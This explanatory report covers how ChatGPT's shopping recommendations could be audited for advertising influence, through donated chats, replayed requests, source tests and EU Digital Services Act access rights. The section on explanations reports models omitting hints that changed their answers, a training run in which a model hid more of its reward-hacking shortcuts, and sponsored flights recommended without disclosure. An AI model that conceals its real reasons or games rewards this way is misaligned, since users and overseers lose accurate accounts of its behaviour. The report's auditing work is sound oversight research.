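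Donors can supply some of the missing information about ads. A screenshot in OpenAI's announcement of its ad test shows an "Ads History" panel that lists the brands a user has seen and when. The auditor could match these times to conversations, unless the donor had cleared the panel. Donors could also ask OpenAI for the underlying data under the GDPR, since a record of which ads a person saw is probably personal data.

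Donated conversations reveal some of the facts ChatGPT has saved about users. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 of the donors and noticed that whenever ChatGPT saved a fact, the export contained a message to an internal tool called "bio". They found 2,050 saved facts this way. For 96% of them, the user's message didn't explicitly ask ChatGPT to remember anything, so donors may not know what ChatGPT has stored about them.

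ChatGPT's memory has since become harder to reconstruct. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that changes continually and can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Memory can also influence ChatGPT's search queries. Under an answer, ChatGPT may list the remembered facts it used, but OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete. An export might therefore show that in March ChatGPT saved a user's interest in gaming, but not whether this affected which laptop it recommended in June.

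The table compares what each route is likely to capture for ChatGPT.

| | Data export | Browser extension | Shared link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier conversations | Yes, unless deleted | No | No |
| Retrieved pages | Unclear | Partly | Apparently not |
| Product cards | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Ads | Apparently not | Yes | Unclear |
| Remembered facts | Some | Only those on screen | No |

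### What real users add

Real requests are messier than the ones researchers write. A student might type "need smth light for uni, old acer died" and mention a budget only three messages later. Donors also wrote their messages before they had heard of the study. This is an advantage over WildChat, a public collection from a free chatbot whose users knew researchers would see their conversations. Donated conversations averaged six turns, compared with 2.6 among similarly active WildChat users.

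Long conversations matter because ChatGPT influences their direction. In the donated histories, it ended 43% of turns with a suggestion or question, and users followed it up just under half the time. If ChatGPT asks whether the student wants a better screen, a "yes" may lead it to recommend a more expensive laptop. An audit using simulated users with a fixed script would miss this. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled this behaviour, and a manual check found only 75% of its labels correct.

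Real users' accounts are also personalised. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same questions into their own accounts and send back the answers. Nine of the 13 questions were requests for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. When the researchers asked for companies through the API, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers and Patagonia in 91%. In users' own accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%.

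Personalisation may not explain the whole difference, because the app and the API can give different answers even without it. The researchers also simulated users by giving the models written profiles, and in most cases the answers varied at least as much as those from real accounts. This is encouraging for sock-puppet audits, but similar variation doesn't mean that a simulated surgeon gets the same recommendations as a real one.

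### What donated records cannot show

Donated histories contain no controlled comparison. If ChatGPT recommends more expensive laptops to donors who often discuss gaming, the reason may be their budgets, the way they asked or what ChatGPT remembers about them. Each request also usually has only one answer. Since ChatGPT often names different products when someone repeats a request, an auditor can't tell whether two donors got different recommendations because of who they are or by chance.

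Donors also select themselves. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) follows up participants from an earlier donation study. Of the 2,884 regular ChatGPT users in that study, only 767 (27%) had completed it and donated their history. People with embarrassing or confidential chats may be the least willing to donate, and they may also have the most personalised accounts.

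The eligibility requirement of 100 conversations narrows the group further by excluding people who only occasionally ask ChatGPT what to buy. In the 300-user study, 61% of donors were men and only four people were 65 or older. Plus subscribers made up 30% of donors. Their plan has no ads, so a similar sample collected today would include people who could not help with an advertising audit.

The histories also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. According to Karnam and colleagues, 35% of conversations included personal data, and details about family and friends were among the most common types. A request for a laptop for a child with dyslexia reveals the child's condition as well as the parent's budget. An auditor who needs only shopping requests should therefore select those requests on the donor's device and collect nothing else.

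### Replaying donated requests

An auditor can run a controlled comparison using real users' wording by resending donated requests to ChatGPT. The auditor selects the shopping requests and removes private details, then sends each request at the same time from accounts that differ only in the factor under test, such as whether they have ads.

Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 960 different requests if each goes to both groups once, as calculated in an earlier section. At nine product or service requests per donor, this would require at least 107 histories. The real number would be higher, because not every request can be replayed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who replayed requests from public collections, left out those that were very specific or mentioned a place that might conflict with their own location in the Netherlands. Personalisation and local shops may matter most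 for such requests.

A replay also runs outside the donor's account. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains how users can upload exported conversations to another account. But OpenAI says ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so the second account may not have the same saved facts about the donor. The model, prices and search results may also have changed since the original conversation. A replay therefore shows how ChatGPT answers an old request now, but can't confirm why it gave the original answer.

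Later messages in a donated conversation are especially hard to replay. "The second one, but cheaper" may refer to a different laptop if ChatGPT's list has changed. The auditor can either replay the first message alone, which loses the rest of the conversation, or paste in the original exchange and ask for the next answer. The second option keeps the context, but ChatGPT then continues from a recommendation it might no longer make.

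Donors can avoid some of these problems by running the test themselves. OpenAI now lets users choose whether a temporary chat uses their existing memories and custom instructions. Each donor could send the same laptop request in one temporary chat with personalisation and another without it, in random order, and copy both answers. Suppose 400 donors do this and the difference in price between their two recommended laptops has a standard deviation of 200 euros. The 95% margin of error on the average difference is then:

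1.96 × 200 / √400 ≈ 20 euros

This design would measure the effect of real memories without the auditor seeing them. It can't test ads, because temporary chats don't show any. It also relies on donors to follow the instructions, and they may quit if the task is long. Wang, Ho and Koyejo kept their survey to 13 questions because people dropped out of longer ones.

### Users as auditors

In user-led auditing, ordinary users look for failures and report them. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people compare a system's outputs side by side, see examples of other users' reports, and discuss and verify what they find. For three weeks, 45 users tested it on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the tool and the reports. They found the results useful and could imagine using the tool in their own work, though this is weaker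 evidence than actual use.

In a preliminary study, 11 users often found problems when they drew on their own lives, but most did so only when the researchers told them to. An audit of laptop advice could ask a blind user to test recommendations for screen readers, or a repair technician to check claims about replaceable batteries. These users may spot errors that a researcher would miss.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on shopping assistants with 71 participants. Language models suggested scenarios, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With this help, the average share of participants' attempts that provoked a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. However, the suggestions sometimes narrowed what participants tried next, and they often accepted the models' judgements and drafts with few changes. Users may therefore miss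 favouritism towards famous brands if the model that flags failures does not detect it.

The participants were trying to make the shopping assistants fail, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often the assistants fail in normal use. Reports from the public have a similar bias, since few people report a sensible recommendation. Four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which areas the auditors had covered and whether they could reproduce each failure.

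A single user can't easily detect favouritism, because an answer that recommends an advertiser's laptop looks the same whether or not payment influenced it. User reports are more useful for errors that a single case can prove, such as a wrong "Best price" label. Screenshots are easy to fake, so an auditor should try to reproduce the error before accusing the company.

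## Whether citations and explanations show the real reasons

The easiest way to audit a recommendation is to ask the assistant for its reasons or to open the pages it cites. Both can be done in a few minutes. ChatGPT might tell a laptop shopper that it chose a Lenovo because the laptop is light, costs 899 euros and has good reviews. All of this can be true even if ChatGPT chose the laptop for other reasons.

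An explanation is plausible if it gives a sensible reason for the choice, and faithful if it names the factors that changed the answer. If ChatGPT would have named the Lenovo just as often at 999 euros, an explanation that cites the price is plausible but not faithful. The same is true if the explanation leaves out a hidden instruction to favour Lenovo that changed the answer.

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation need not match the process that produced the recommendation. The marketer's analysis of ChatGPT's metadata suggested that ChatGPT came up with a toy's name before looking up its 4.8-star rating. If so, the rating can hardly have been the reason for suggesting the toy, even though it would sound like a natural explanation.

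### Retrieved and displayed sources

Retrieved sources are the pages a search returns to the assistant, and displayed sources are the smaller set it shows the user. ChatGPT's API reports both, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could compare them in their audit of product queries. On average, a search returned 37.38 pages from 13.48 websites, and the answer cited 3.22 pages from 2.62 websites. Every cited page was among those the search returned, which suggests that ChatGPT wasn't inventing its links.

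The researchers could not make the same comparison for Gemini because its API lists only the sources it associates with the answer, not all those the search returned. A short list therefore doesn't mean that Gemini read less than ChatGPT.

What users see also depends on page design. About a fifth of the answers in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps displayed no source. Gemini's app attaches its citations to particular passages. In answers with citations, these passages made up a median of 39% of the text. Google's AI Overviews showed an average of 5.83 pages within the text and 7.17 in a separate panel, so two auditors could record different sources for the same answer.

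Neither set of sources shows what influenced the recommendation. The model may not have used most of the 37 retrieved pages, or an uncited one may have determined its choice. The laptop's name may also have come from the model's training data, and the cited review may just happen to agree with the recommendation. Checking that the review praises the laptop's battery is a worthwhile test of whether the page supports the claim, but it can't show whether ChatGPT would have chosen differently without that page.

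### Removing or altering a source

To test a page's influence, an auditor can remove it and see whether the recommendation changes. Let D be the full set of pages, d the page to test and x the laptop:

influence of d = P(x | D) − P(x | D without d)

If the model names the laptop in 40% of answers when a certain review is included and 25% when it is left out, the review's influence is 15 percentage points. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a difference this large takes about 150 answers in each group. Testing 37 pages one at a time, with one shared comparison group, would take about 5,700 answers.

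Removing single pages can also miss influence that several pages share. Suppose two reviews praise the laptop, and the model names it in 40% of answers when given at least one of them but only 15% when given neither. Removing either review alone changes nothing, so neither would appear to have any influence. The auditor can avoid this by removing a random half of the pages each time. About 300 answers would be enough to estimate a 15-point average effect for any of the 37 pages, although if all 37 were tested, about two would appear to have an effect by chance.

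Deleting a page also moves the others up, and the order of products affected the models' choices in the experiments with mock shops. It is therefore better to replace the page with an irrelevant one of similar length. The auditor can also alter the page, such as by swapping the names "Lenovo" and "Asus" throughout a review. If the recommendation switches too, the model is using the review. If the model still recommends the Lenovo after the auditor has swapped the names on every page, the preference probably comes from training.

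Outsiders can't remove someone else's page from ChatGPT's own search. They have to run a search themselves and supply the pages through the API, which leaves out OpenAI's selection of sources and the app's hidden instructions. ChatGPT lets websites keep their pages out of its search results, so a publisher could run a more realistic test. A publisher with 200 laptop reviews could block a random half of them for a month and compare how often ChatGPT recommends the laptops praised in each half. The publisher would lose some visitors, and the blocked reviews might still affect the recommendations through the training data or other sites that quote them.

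### Hints that models don't mention

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then answers it again with the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" added, where C is a random option that the model did not choose the first time. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

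Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) described such tests on two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to a summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation gives shoppers no good reason to assume it is honest.

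Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted it better than model size did. Some, but not all, newer models can therefore acknowledge hints much more often than the two in the 2025 tests.

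How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged hints that appealed to another person's opinion 53.9% of the time. A shopper who mentions that a brother strongly recommends Dell gives ChatGPT a similar hint, and ChatGPT might then recommend a Dell but cite only battery life and price.

The most important result for shoppers is that words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. Part of the gap may arise simply because a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out a lot. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, also distinguishes between using words related to a hint and accurately describing its influence. Whatever the cause of the gap, a shopper who reads only the final answer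 misses the information.

The percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young cites an analysis in which three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of five points between two assistants would therefore mean little unless the same method produced both figures.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it, which the reasoning would then give. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as an account of why C is right, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know whether payment influences the recommendation. If a sponsorship instruction led the model to look harder for a laptop's strengths, a list of those strengths would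 be accurate but would not mention the sponsorship.

Quiz questions also differ greatly from shopping advice. The closest evidence comes from the flight-booking experiment, in which models often recommended a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship.

### Training that changes the reasoning but not the behaviour

Training a model to give better explanations in order to fix unfaithful ones can go wrong, as a training run Google described in October 2026 shows. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. The training also put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

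Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the results. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but solutions with the features of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled:

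1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although the run was small and not part of any production model's training.

The same could happen with recommendations. If a company's raters marked down every explanation that mentioned a sponsor, the model might learn to stop mentioning sponsors while still favouring them. The explanations would look better but be less useful to auditors. Written reasoning may also reveal less in future. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model can work outside the usual sequence of steps.

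### Checking an agent against its instructions

An auditor who had an assistant's hidden instructions would still have to check whether the assistant followed them. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, did this for an agent built on GPT-4o that helped young adults think about their careers. The conversations they checked came from a randomised trial that compared the agent with a written questionnaire. The trial ran twice in 2025, first with students and then with a national sample, and its organisers rewrote the agent's instructions in between.

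The researchers analysed all 17,930 turns from the agent and its 185 users. Two people labelled a sample, and language models that agreed well enough with them labelled the rest. The table compares some of the agent's instructions with what it did.

| Instruction | Study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | 72% of replies did |
| Use the scripted ending | Second | 98% of sessions did |
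| Ask only one question at a time | First | 39% of the agent's turns asked for two or more answers |
| Get at least 15 responses from the user | First | 7% of sessions did |
| Don't automatically validate what the user says | Second | 51.7% of the agent's turns contained praise or reassurance |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | 1.2% of the agent's turns contained a challenge |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that someone could check by counting, and none about its manner. The first two and last two rows fit this well, but the middle two show that the agent can break a countable rule too, so the main benefit of such a rule is that failures are easy to notice. Compliance also declined during a session, with 82% of replies keeping to the length limit early on and 62% after the fifteenth turn.

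The instruction to challenge users seems to have had no effect, because the rate of challenges was 1.1% in the first study, which didn't include that instruction. The users also differed between the studies, and the two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but neither problem is likely to hide a large effect. The figure for praise needs more caution because it includes brief openers such as "Great". Without them, the agent praised users in about a third of its turns.

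GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow instructions about manner more closely. Still, even a published instruction from OpenAI to "treat all brands fairly" would be weak evidence that ChatGPT does so. It would be much easier to check whether ChatGPT follows an instruction to state the price and seller of every laptop. Similarly, if ChatGPT cites one of its rules to explain a recommendation, the rule's existence does not show that it affected the choice.

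### A convincing reason for every decision

A company that wanted to hide the real reason for a decision could always find another reason that fits the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove this in *The Bouncer Problem* for systems that make yes-or-no decisions and explain them to users over the internet. They compare such a system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes.

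To hide a factor, the system first makes its decision using every factor, including that one. It then finds a second rule that uses only acceptable factors and gives the same result for this user, and presents that rule as the explanation. Such a rule always exists because each acceptable rule gives the user either a yes or a no, and each has an opposite that gives the other answer. Exactly half of all possible acceptable rules therefore fit the decision.

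Suppose an assistant secretly favours laptops from one sponsor. It can recommend the sponsor's laptop to one shopper for its weight when it is the lightest available, and to another for its longer battery life when a rival's laptop is lighter. Each shopper can confirm that the stated fact is true and supports the recommendation, but neither can tell from a single explanation that the sponsorship decided the choice.

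The proof shows what a dishonest company could do, but it is not evidence that any company does it. The hint experiments suggest that explanations can leave out the real cause even when nobody planned it, and the user is no more able to notice the omission in that case.

Comparing decisions can still reveal a hidden factor. If the factor ever changes the outcome, there must be at least two cases that are identical in every acceptable respect but have different outcomes. Le Merrer and Trédan call these an incoherent pair. For the bouncer, such a pair would be two people with the same shoes, only one of whom gets in.

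Such pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on 1,000 German credit records and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as the factors to hide. Changing all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while changing only sex and marital status did so in 0.27%. By their calculation, a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction. (The textbook formula, ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p), gives about 110 and 1,700, which is still far more than most people would try.)

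False explanations are harder to detect in an assistant than in a credit model. Le Merrer and Trédan note that recommending one item does not rule out recommending another, so two different recommendations need not contradict each other. ChatGPT also often names different laptops when given the same request again. An auditor therefore has to compare how often the sponsor's laptop appears across many answers, which again requires the exclusion test and its large samples.

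### Comparing many users' explanations

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their observations. The company can invent a new rule for each user, but a group of users can check whether any single rule fits all their cases. If one shopper is told that the assistant chose a laptop because it was light, and another asked for a light laptop and got a heavier one from the same maker, they have a reason to look further.

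Suppose shoppers who asked for a light laptop donate 400 answers. In 200 of them, the sponsor's laptop was the lightest suitable one, and the assistant recommended it 60% of the time, usually citing its weight. In the other 200, a rival's laptop was lighter, but the assistant still recommended the sponsor's 55% of the time, usually citing something else. If weight were the main reason, the rate should have fallen by much more than 5 percentage points. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the answers suggest that being the lightest raises the sponsor's recommendation rate by at most about 15 points.

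The recommendation hardly changed when the stated reason no longer applied, which is useful evidence that the stated reason wasn't the real one. The change in the stated reasons proves little by itself, because an honest adviser also mentions the strengths of whichever laptop it picks. The steady recommendation doesn't show that the sponsorship was responsible, because donated answers contain no controlled comparison.

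The auditor can, however, use the pooled explanations to choose which factors to test in a controlled experiment.

Le Merrer and Trédan point out that a company can limit or block a user who sends the many queries needed to find a contradiction. Pooling would avoid this problem, because several hundred people who each contribute a few ordinary conversations would not reach such a limit.

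## Audits and data access from inside the company

OpenAI could check its own records to answer many of the questions that outside tests leave open. An outsider may need thousands of answers to find out whether advertising makes ChatGPT more likely to recommend a laptop. Someone with internal access could read everything the model received before it wrote an answer and see whether that included an advertiser's name or payment.

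### Records that would test the advertising promise

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertising could affect an answer by several routes, and each would leave its own traces.

| Record | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, with the date of every change | Whether OpenAI told ChatGPT to favour certain companies | Bias from training |
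| The model's full input for a sample of answers | Whether an ad or an advertiser's status reached the model | Bias from training |
| Retrieval logs, including pages the system dropped | Whether advertisers' pages survive selection more often than similar pages | Laptops the model names without searching |
| Inputs and weights for ranking merchants | Whether ad spending or commission counts | Inputs that stand in for payment, such as a "trusted partner" score |
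| Training examples, raters' guidelines and reward scores | Whether training rewarded answers that named advertisers | Side effects that nobody measured |
| Internal experiments and the reasons for launching each version | Whether answers changed with advertising switched off | Experiments that nobody ran |

The reasons for launching a version matter because advertising can influence answers even when the model is given no information about ads. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT, and one happens to produce longer shopping conversations and more clicks on ads. If the company launches that version because it brings in more revenue, advertising has influenced the answers, even though the model's instructions and inputs would show no sign of it.

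OpenAI may not hold all the retrieval records. Lorente and Gardhouse quote its statement that ChatGPT search uses outside search providers and content from partners. OpenAI's logs might show that a laptop review was the third result returned, but not why the search provider ranked it third.

The most useful internal test would be an experiment, because only OpenAI can run ChatGPT without its connections to advertising data. The company could take 100,000 past shopping requests and run each one twice, once through the normal system and once with those connections removed. If a laptop appears in about 30% of answers, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

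1.96 × √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 100,000) ≈ 0.4 percentage points

This test would still miss a bias learned in training, because both runs use the same model. Training a second model without the suspect data would be very expensive. For less money, the auditor could compare copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training. If the model recommended advertisers' laptops more often after one stage, but not similar laptops, the auditor would know which training data to examine.

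### Who can demand the records

The *Digital Services Act* gives auditors, regulators and researchers different rights to access such records. The duties in the table start to apply to ChatGPT in January 2027, four months after its designation. OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises ChatGPT together with the European Commission.

| Power | Who asks | Who decides | What OpenAI can refuse | First effect on ChatGPT |
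|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit (Article 37) | An auditor that OpenAI hires | The auditor | Nothing the auditor needs, but it can redact the public report | Audited period starts in January 2027 |
| Explanation of algorithms (Article 40(3)) | Irish regulator or Commission | The same | The article lists no grounds | January 2027 |
| Internal data for research (Article 40(4)) | Vetted researchers | Irish regulator | It can ask for changes on two grounds | January 2027 |
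| Publicly accessible data (Article 40(12)) | Researchers, including those at non-profits | OpenAI at first, with complaints to regulators | Requests that fail the conditions | January 2027 |
| Advertisement repository (Article 39) | Anyone | No approval needed | Some details of ads it has removed | January 2027 |
| Inspection (Article 69) and monitoring (Article 72) | Commission | Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | Nothing, once the Commission issues a formal decision | Probably since designation |

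The last row is marked "probably" because the Commission's powers are in a different chapter from the duties with the four-month delay. Until January, the Commission could use those powers only to check compliance with the general rules that already applied to ChatGPT.

#### Audits and explanations

An Article 37 audit covers the company's duties under the DSA and any codes of conduct it has joined. OpenAI's promise about ads falls under neither, so an auditor could give ChatGPT a clean report without testing the promise. But OpenAI also has to assess risks to consumer protection. If it listed the separation of ads from answers as a measure that reduces those risks, the auditor would have to judge whether the separation is effective.

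*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. The company must give them access to data, staff, computer systems and testing environments, and help them get information held by its contractors, which could include a search provider's records. The preamble mentions chat functions built on language models, and suggests combining logs with tests in simulated environments. If a system personalises its results, auditors should sample different groups of users or justify their margin of error.

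ChatGPT's first audit report is due within a year of the start of the audited period, so around the beginning of 2028. OpenAI then has up to three months to publish it, according to the legal text from the Council of the EU. The company can remove confidential information from the public version but must send the full report to the regulators.

Article 40(3) may produce results sooner. It lets regulators ask OpenAI to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. "Testing" should cover experiments with advertising switched off, if OpenAI has run any. A separate paragraph lets regulators request the underlying data, but they may use it only to check compliance with the DSA. The Irish regulator therefore probably couldn't pass ChatGPT's logs to a consumer authority investigating whether the advertising promise was misleading.

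#### Access for researchers

Article 40(4) lets researchers apply for data that is not public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess what the company does about them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists negative effects on "a high level of consumer protection" among these risks, so a study of whether advertising biases ChatGPT's product advice could qualify.

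Researchers in Germany can apply through the German regulator, but the Irish one decides. It has 80 working days, about four months, and can extend this. OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks, it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. An application made in early January 2027 might produce data in May or June if nothing goes wrong.

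Commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing researchers access to data. The regulator can instead impose stricter conditions, such as letting researchers analyse the data only in a secure environment. Companies should also publish catalogues of the data they hold, though researchers may ask for data that isn't listed. This helps an auditor who does not know what OpenAI calls its retrieval logs.

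Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible in the service and does not require researchers to go through a regulator. It is unclear how this applies to ChatGPT, where most answers do not exist until someone asks a question. If the article covered new answers, auditors would have a legal basis for sending automated requests. On a narrower reading, it might cover little more than business profiles and shared conversations.

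#### The advertisement repository

Under Article 39, OpenAI must run a public archive of ads that is searchable and available through an API. For each ad, the archive shows the content, the advertiser, who paid, when the ad ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The entry stays up for a year after the ad last appeared. The archive does not have to include the price, the conversation or the answer ChatGPT gave above the ad.

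The dates could be very useful to outside auditors. Suppose an auditor asks ChatGPT the same laptop questions every week from January, and the archive later shows that 20 laptop makers began to advertise in March. If ChatGPT's rate of naming those makers rises from 30% to 36%, while the rate for similar companies that don't advertise rises from 30% to 33%, the advertisers have gained 3 percentage points more than the others. The auditor has to start collecting answers before the campaigns begin, because nobody can query the January version of ChatGPT in March. Companies tend to advertise when they launch new products, so the 3-point difference would justify an investigation but would not prove that payment was the cause.

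#### Inspections and monitoring

The Commission has the strongest powers. Its inspectors can enter OpenAI's premises, copy records, question staff and demand explanations of the company's algorithms. Under Article 72, the Commission can also order access to databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts and require the company to keep documents. It could fine OpenAI up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for refusing an inspection or supplying misleading information.

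An order to keep documents could matter most for ChatGPT, because auditors can't examine old instructions and logs once the company has deleted them. In January 2025, the Commission ordered X to preserve documents about changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of that year.

### What the first audits tested

Nineteen companies published their first DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all of them and found that, on systemic risks, the auditors mostly checked procedures. They asked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Only X received negative opinions on the systemic-risk duties. In four cases the auditors gave no opinion because the Commission was already investigating the company.

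The most relevant check was of YouTube's recommender systems. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that the accounting firm EY inspected their documentation and code and determined that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. An outsider can't make this comparison. However, it does not show how much each parameter counted or whether any unpublished factor also mattered. In the same audit report, EY declined to give any assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms.

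EY compared YouTube's published criteria with its system while auditing how YouTube handles systemic risks. Very large search engines have the same duties on systemic risks, so ChatGPT's auditors could also compare OpenAI's published criteria with its system. This would be harder than for YouTube, because a language model's code doesn't show how much price affects its recommendations, and the auditors would have to measure that by experiment.

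Holznagel found little sign that auditors had tested the services extensively themselves. Facebook, for example, must offer a feed without profiling, and campaign groups had complained that this feed did not stay switched on. EY's report did not mention the problem, though a tester with a phone could have found it in a few minutes.

Later audits have produced more findings against at least one large company. Google (2025) responded to 21 negative findings from audits of its services, including Google Search, for the year to May 2025. It objected that a single negative finding makes the overall opinion on a service negative, even if the problem was an isolated event, poor documentation or something the company had already fixed. This is a reasonable complaint about the overall opinion, and it means readers should look at the individual findings, since a negative opinion on a search engine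 may have nothing to do with how it ranks results.

Audit results improved across companies in the second year. In KPMG's (2026) count, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Companies may have become better at complying, or only at documenting their compliance. KPMG also performs these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

### How access requests have fared

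Researchers have been able to apply for internal data only since 29 October 2025. By the end of that year, Germany's regulator had received eight applications, and applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land (2026). These figures cover two months in one country and don't show why the applicants withdrew, so they are weak evidence about how the system works now. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reported in December 2025 that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research.

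The most relevant project so far is by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted-researcher access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews threaten media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. The project shows that researchers can use Article 40(4) to study answers that a language model writes. But it concerns what happens to publishers after the answer appears. To study why an answer cites one laptop review and ignores another, researchers would need different data, including the pages that the system retrieved and dropped.

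The record on access to public data is longer but not encouraging. The Commission preliminarily found in July 2024 that X was failing to give researchers proper access, and reached similar preliminary findings on Meta and TikTok in October 2025. AliExpress, an online marketplace, avoided a decision on data access by making binding commitments. The Commission also fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, partly over failures in its ad repository. OpenAI will therefore know that a poor repository can lead to a large fine, but researchers may wait a long time for a remedy because the DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case.

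### Paid by the company, without a settled standard

OpenAI will choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Most of the first audits went to the Big Four accounting firms, which sell many other services to large companies.

The DSA provides some protection against this. It bars auditors from selling the company related services in the 12 months before or after an audit, auditing the same company for more than ten years, or charging a fee that depends on the result. Companies also pay the firms that audit their finances. The reports on X and Google show that paid auditors sometimes criticise their clients. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, assessed how X handled systemic risks even though the Commission had opened an investigation, and said it had seen no evidence that the risk assessments were robust.

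These rules reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it, because the company can still choose a more lenient auditor next time. The Commission could appoint its own experts under Article 72. It charges very large services a supervisory fee to cover its costs, so companies could pay for these experts without choosing them. However, the fee cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a loss-making company would pay nothing.

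The lack of a settled standard may be a bigger problem. Holznagel notes that EY's report on Facebook mostly repeated the law's wording as its audit criteria, added Facebook's own definitions where they existed, and left legal interpretation to Facebook's parent company, Meta. The audit could therefore show only that Facebook had met Meta's own reading of the law.

Auditors can reply that the Commission's rules tell them to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks, and that a private firm should not decide what an untested law means. Holznagel answers that the law requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA itself, which they can't do without interpreting it. Holznagel has the better argument, though the wording of the rules partly supports the auditors. FTI, for example, applied published readability tests to X's terms and conditions, so readers can see the standard and disagree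 with it.

A weak benchmark could make an audit of ChatGPT nearly worthless. If OpenAI defined the independence of answers as "ads appear in a separate box", an auditor could confirm it from a screenshot without testing whether advertising affects the answers. A useful benchmark would be, for instance, that starting to advertise must not change how often ChatGPT recommends a company by more than one percentage point.

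Auditors also left large gaps. EY skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit because the Commission was investigating them and might have contrary evidence. A firm's fear of being proved wrong is understandable, but the provisions under investigation are the ones people most want audited. If the Commission opened a case about ads in ChatGPT, the same practice would leave the advertising system unaudited.

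### Whether the audited system is the one in use

An auditor who tests ChatGPT inside OpenAI needs to know that users get the same system. The test version might have different instructions, no ads or an older model. Such differences can be accidental, but companies have also created them on purpose. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests.

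The Commission's audit rules define a "misstatement" to include an error or omission, intentional or not, in the testing environment that a company provides. Auditors may also test the live system, including by collecting its output automatically.

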